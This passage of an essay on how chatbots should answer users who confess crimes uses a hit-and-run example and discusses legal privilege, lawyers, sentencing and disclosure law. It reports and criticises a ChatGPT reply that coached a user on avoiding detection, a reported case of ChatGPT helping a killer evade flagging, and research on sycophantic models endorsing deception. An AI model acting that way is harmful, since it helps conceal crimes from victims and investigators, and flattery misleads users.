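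Both documents would let a chatbot tell Schaefer that he could stay silent and see a lawyer. The other advice, about how to keep anyone from connecting him to the damage, is hard to reconcile with either document. Neither explicitly requires the model to warn a confessing user that the chat isn't privileged, though Anthropic's preference for volunteering useful information suggests that it should.

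There doesn't seem to be a published test of how current models respond when users admit past crimes. The closest evidence is about flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. These experiments dealt with personal conflicts rather than crimes, and developers have since replaced the models studied. But someone who has just hurt a stranger may badly want to hear that it wasn't his fault, and a model that tends to agree with users might tell him so.

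A simple test would be to give each model many versions of a confession, varying the crime, the victim's condition and whether the user asks for help hiding it. Lawyers could then grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

### A driver who hit a cyclist

Suppose a user writes, "I hit a cyclist last night and drove off. I don't know what to do." The table compares four ways a chatbot might reply.

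| Reply | Honesty | The cyclist's interests | The driver's rights | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for details of the crash | Poor if he thinks the chat is secret | Poor, unless the first question is whether the cyclist has had help | Poor, because each answer is potential evidence | Better only if investigators find the chat |
| Advise him how to hide it | Poor if it assures him he will be safe | Very poor | Poor, because he may commit another crime | Very poor |
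| Urge him to go to the police at once | Fair, but omits that he can see a lawyer first | Good, though slower than calling 911 | Poor, because he may give up his right to silence without understanding it | Good |
| Get help for the cyclist, then warn him about the chat and point him to a lawyer | Good | Good | Good | Uncertain, because the lawyer may advise silence |

Asking for details could help prosecutors a lot and would do little to improve the chatbot's answer, although chatbots normally give better answers when they know more. If it asks the driver whether he had been drinking and he types "three or four beers", he may have created the best evidence of drunk driving, because a breath test the next afternoon would probably find nothing. The chatbot should ask only whether anyone has helped the cyclist.

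Advising the driver on how to conceal what happened could leave the cyclist in a ditch. It is also bad for the driver, because secretly replacing a cracked windscreen to defeat an investigation is usually another crime.

Telling him to go to the police at once is a much better reply, and some people will think it the only decent one. It also has some legal support. California requires a driver involved in a crash that injures someone to report it to the police within 24 hours, and English law sets the same limit for a driver who didn't exchange details at the scene. The right to silence doesn't cancel such duties altogether. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring drivers in accidents to stop and leave their names, even though this might help prosecutors.

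So a chatbot that told the driver to keep quiet until he could see a lawyer next week would be giving him bad advice. But a duty to report a crash doesn't oblige him to explain it in a police interview. The California statute lets a driver "cause" someone else to make the report, which may allow a lawyer to do it.

The fourth reply could be quite short:

> The cyclist may still need help. Unless you're certain someone has found him, call 911 now and tell them where the crash happened. After that, please don't write any more about it here. This chat isn't privileged, and police can get it with a warrant. Call a criminal defence lawyer today, because you may have only hours to report the crash. The lawyer can contact the police for you. Don't repair the car or delete anything.

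This reply doesn't tell the driver that the 911 call might help convict him. Emergency services record calls and can usually see the caller's number, so leaving this out conflicts somewhat with a rule about volunteering information. But the call should still come before the warning when someone may be dying, because a warning at that point might stop him from calling. He can give the location and say that someone is hurt without describing the crash. If he asks whether the call could identify him, the chatbot should say that it could.

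A chatbot can also raise moral considerations, as the American Bar Association's model rules allow lawyers to do with clients. It could tell the driver that the cyclist's family will want to know what happened, and that a lawyer can help him come forward.

### Why surrender through a lawyer?

A driver who walks into a police station alone will probably start explaining himself. He may guess at his speed, get the time wrong, or say he "didn't see" the cyclist when he means he saw him too late. The prosecutor can use all of this at trial, and a wrong guess can look like a lie once the police have video.

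A lawyer can find out whether the police are looking for the person who confessed and arrange a time for him to surrender. This may spare him an arrest at work on a Friday afternoon and a weekend in jail. The lawyer can also bring the documents a judge will want when deciding whether to release him. In *Do Attorneys Really Matter?* (2002), Douglas Colbert, Ray Paternoster and Shawn Bushway found that defendants with lawyers at bail hearings in Baltimore were more than two and a half times as likely as those without to be released on a promise to return to court.

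The lawyer's other job is to control what the driver discloses, and to whom. Under Rule 410 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, prosecutors generally can't use statements a defendant made during plea discussions with a prosecutor. The rule doesn't normally cover what he told a detective in the hope of leniency. Before a client talks to prosecutors, his lawyer often negotiates a written agreement that limits how they can use his words. Such agreements commonly still let the government follow up leads from the conversation and use his statements to contradict him if he later testifies to something different.

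Plea decisions are harder still. Someone who pleads guilty can lose a professional licence or the right to stay in the country, and in *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010) the Supreme Court held that a defence lawyer must advise a client about the risk of deportation. A chatbot could mention that risk, but it has no experience with the local prosecutor, lacks the police file and can't negotiate a deal. OpenAI's usage policy forbids people to use its services for tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement.

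Lawyers also give bad advice. In *Lafler v. Cooper* (2012), a Michigan man had shot a woman below the waist, and his lawyer told him that prosecutors therefore couldn't prove he meant to kill her. The man turned down a plea offer with a minimum sentence of 51 to 85 months. A jury convicted him, and he received 185 to 360 months. The Supreme Court held that he had received ineffective assistance of counsel during plea bargaining.

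"Call a lawyer" may also be useless advice to someone who can't afford one. The US constitutional right to an appointed lawyer generally begins once a case has formally started, so the state needn't provide one to someone who is only worried about being charged. Some public defenders will talk to people before charges, and many bar associations offer cheap first consultations, so a good reply would help the person look for these. England does better, because anyone the police hold for questioning there can get free legal advice, whatever their income.

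"Say nothing" is also riskier advice in England, where courts have been able since 1995 to draw conclusions against a defendant who relies at trial on a fact he could reasonably have mentioned when police questioned him. A chatbot that repeats the American rule to an English driver could damage his defence.

### What accepting responsibility is worth

Federal sentencing offers the clearest figures on the value of an early admission. The U.S. Sentencing Guidelines assign each offence a level, then combine it with the defendant's criminal history to give a sentencing range in months. Under section 3E1.1 of the 2025 manual, a defendant who "clearly demonstrates acceptance of responsibility" gets two levels off. He gets one more level off if his level was at least 16 before the reduction, he announced his guilty plea early enough to spare the government from preparing for trial, and prosecutors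 request it.

These are the ranges for someone in the first criminal history category, which covers people with little or no record:

| What the defendant did | Offence level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Did not accept responsibility | 20 | 33–41 months |
| Accepted responsibility but pleaded too late for the third level | 18 | 27–33 months |
| Accepted responsibility and pleaded early | 17 | 24–30 months |
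| Obstructed the investigation and got no reduction | 22 | 41–51 months |

The full reduction takes nine months off the bottom of the range and 11 off the top. Obstruction normally adds two levels and, except in unusual cases, also disqualifies the defendant from the reduction. Someone who followed a chatbot's advice to destroy evidence could therefore face a range starting at 41 months (last row) instead of 24.

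A guilty plea doesn't guarantee the reduction. The defendant must truthfully admit the conduct behind his conviction and must not falsely deny related conduct, although he may stay silent about it. This is difficult to get right without a lawyer. Under the commentary to section 3E1.1, prompt voluntary surrender and early payment to victims also count in his favour. Confessing only to ChatGPT would not help him get the reduction.

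Until November 2025, the manual contained a separate ground for a lower sentence when someone revealed a crime that the authorities would probably never have discovered. The Sentencing Commission removed it along with most other provisions of that kind. Judges can still consider such a disclosure, and they don't have to sentence within the ranges, but its effect on the sentence now depends more on how well the defence presents it.

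The driver in the example would probably face state charges, so he couldn't count on these numbers. His lawyer would have to work out what an early plea was worth in the local court.

### Does a warning help guilty people escape?

The argument against the warning is that it may protect a driver who injured a cyclist and fled, while doing nothing for the cyclist. The driver is about to describe what he did in writing when a company's software tells him to stop. If the police have no witness or video, his next three messages might have convicted him.

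Referring the user to a lawyer doesn't guarantee that he will come forward. In 1986 a driver in Palm Beach County, Florida, killed Mark Baltes and left the scene. The driver consulted a lawyer, Barry Krischer, who had someone approach prosecutors about a plea without naming the driver. Baltes's family sued to learn the name, and in 1988 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected it.

Honesty is the better argument for warning the driver that his chat isn't privileged. Many users believe their chats have legal protection, and the chatbot's friendly, patient manner does nothing to correct them. A company that knows this and lets a user go on confessing is taking advantage of his mistake, even if it doesn't want him convicted. Defenders of the warning can also reply that the driver already has the right to stay silent and consult a lawyer, which a rich suspect would learn from his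 lawyer straight away. That isn't quite accurate, because the warning corrects his belief that the chat is privileged rather than telling him about a right he has.

The warning would also reach people who have committed no crime. Someone may say "I killed him" when his friend died in an accident that wasn't his fault. The driver may have hit a kerb and imagined the rest. People in shock are bad judges of their own guilt, and a jury may take their words literally.

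Nobody has measured how many guilty people would escape conviction if chatbots warned users before they confessed, but *Miranda* warnings offer a rough comparison. Paul Cassell, a critic of *Miranda*, estimated in *Miranda's Social Costs* (1996) that prosecutors lost convictions in 3.8 percent of serious cases because of the ruling. Stephen Schulhofer reworked the figures in *Miranda's Practical Effect* (1996) and put the loss at no more than 0.78 percent. The numbers are low partly because most suspects talk anyway. When Richard Leo observed 182 police interrogations for *Inside the Interrogation Room* (1996), more than three-quarters of the suspects gave up their rights. A chatbot's warning could have a larger effect, since a user can close the app, or a smaller one, since he may have already typed the most incriminating part.

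On balance the chatbot should give the warning. It will stop some users from sending messages that a case would have depended on. But the police can still investigate the crash, and nobody designed chatbots to collect confessions. People would have good reason to distrust a chatbot that stayed quiet so that they would incriminate themselves.

That conclusion doesn't justify what ChatGPT told Schaefer. A useful test is whether the advice would be just as appropriate for an innocent person. "You can ask for a lawyer before you answer questions" passes because innocent suspects need lawyers too, but "The less noise you make, the less likely anyone connects dots" is useful only to someone with something to hide. The model rules for lawyers similarly let a lawyer advise her client to stay silent but not to destroy evidence. By the same reasoning, a chatbot can tell a user to stop typing but shouldn't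 tell him to delete what he has typed.

### When to warn

If a user writes "I hit a cyclist last night and drove off", a warning that the chat could be used as evidence comes too late to prevent that admission. It can still stop them from adding how much they drank, how fast they were driving and where they hid the car, which may matter more at trial. An earlier warning would be better. People often signal that a confession is coming by writing "can I tell you something?" or "hypothetically, how long do you go to jail for", and a chatbot could warn them then.

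If every conversation carried a warning instead, people would soon stop noticing it. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them repeated computer security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance changed.

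Design also makes a big difference. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that Google Chrome users clicked through 70 percent of real browser warnings about insecure websites. Firefox users clicked through only 33 percent of theirs, which looked different and took more clicks to dismiss. The two groups of users may also differ, so design may not explain the whole gap. Still, the figures are a good reason not to conclude from one ignored warning that all warnings are useless.

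A company could use software to detect when a conversation turns to the user's own legal trouble, and then show the warning once. The software would often be wrong, as threat detection is, but its mistakes would do far less harm. For example, a novelist shown an unnecessary sentence about search warrants would lose only a couple of seconds. The company can therefore make the detection sensitive, as long as the warning doesn't appear so often that people learn to ignore it.

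When a company's lawyer interviews an employee about possible wrongdoing, she normally begins by telling him that she represents the company and that only the company can waive the privilege. This *Upjohn* warning takes less than a minute and comes before the employee has said anything damaging. A counselling or companion app could give a similar warning before asking a user what is troubling him.

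The chatbot should use plain words. Many people don't know what "privileged" means, so it is clearer to say "police can get this chat with a warrant, and a court can use it." The chatbot shouldn't say that a lawyer will make the existing chat safe, because a lawyer can't do that.

Threats need different treatment. If a user says he is going to kill his former girlfriend, telling him what not to type might help him avoid detection, as ChatGPT reportedly helped the Tumbler Ridge killer do. The chatbot should refuse to help and try to calm him down. It can tell him that the company may report threats, which might deter him, but it shouldn't explain which words get flagged.

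### Does any law require a warning?

No American law in force appears to require a chatbot to tell users that their conversations aren't privileged. The nearest laws require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to do so at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires a similar notice when a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human, with regular reminders for children.

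These notices might make the problem worse. People seem to worry less about judgement when they think no human is watching, so reminding them that they are talking to a machine could encourage them to confess, unless they are also told that the conversation is stored.

European law requires companies to disclose more. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to tell people who may receive their data and how long it will keep that data, and Britain has kept much the same rule. But the company can put this information in a privacy policy, which few people will read before confessing to a chatbot. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to make clear that their chatbots are AI, but not to explain how a court can use the chat.

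Companies do have to avoid lying. A provider that advertised that courts could not obtain its chats would risk the kind of action that the Federal Trade Commission took against BetterHelp. The law is less clear about a false statement that a model generates in one conversation, which is partly why the claim in *Gates* is interesting.

Human lawyers may be closer to having a duty to warn. Legal 500's *The Risk Radar* (2026) concludes that no ethics rule explicitly requires lawyers to warn clients about chatbots, but that three existing duties together make a strong case for doing so: protecting confidential information, understanding the technology relevant to their work, and explaining significant risks to clients. The article suggests telling clients at the outset to ask their lawyer before discussing their case with public AI tools. It also notes that some courts' standard discovery forms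 now include requests for a party's prompts and the AI's replies, so the other side may routinely request the chats.

That warning would help someone like Heppner, who already had lawyers when he began asking Claude about his defence, but not the driver, who confesses before he has a lawyer. To warn him too, legislators could require the chatbot to give a short factual notice when a conversation turns to the user's own crime. The companies might object that this compels them to speak, but in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the Supreme Court gave states considerable room to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising. Courts have disagreed about how far that reasoning extends beyond advertising. The harder drafting problem is defining when the duty begins, because a statute that covered every mention of a crime would produce constant warnings, which people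 ignore.
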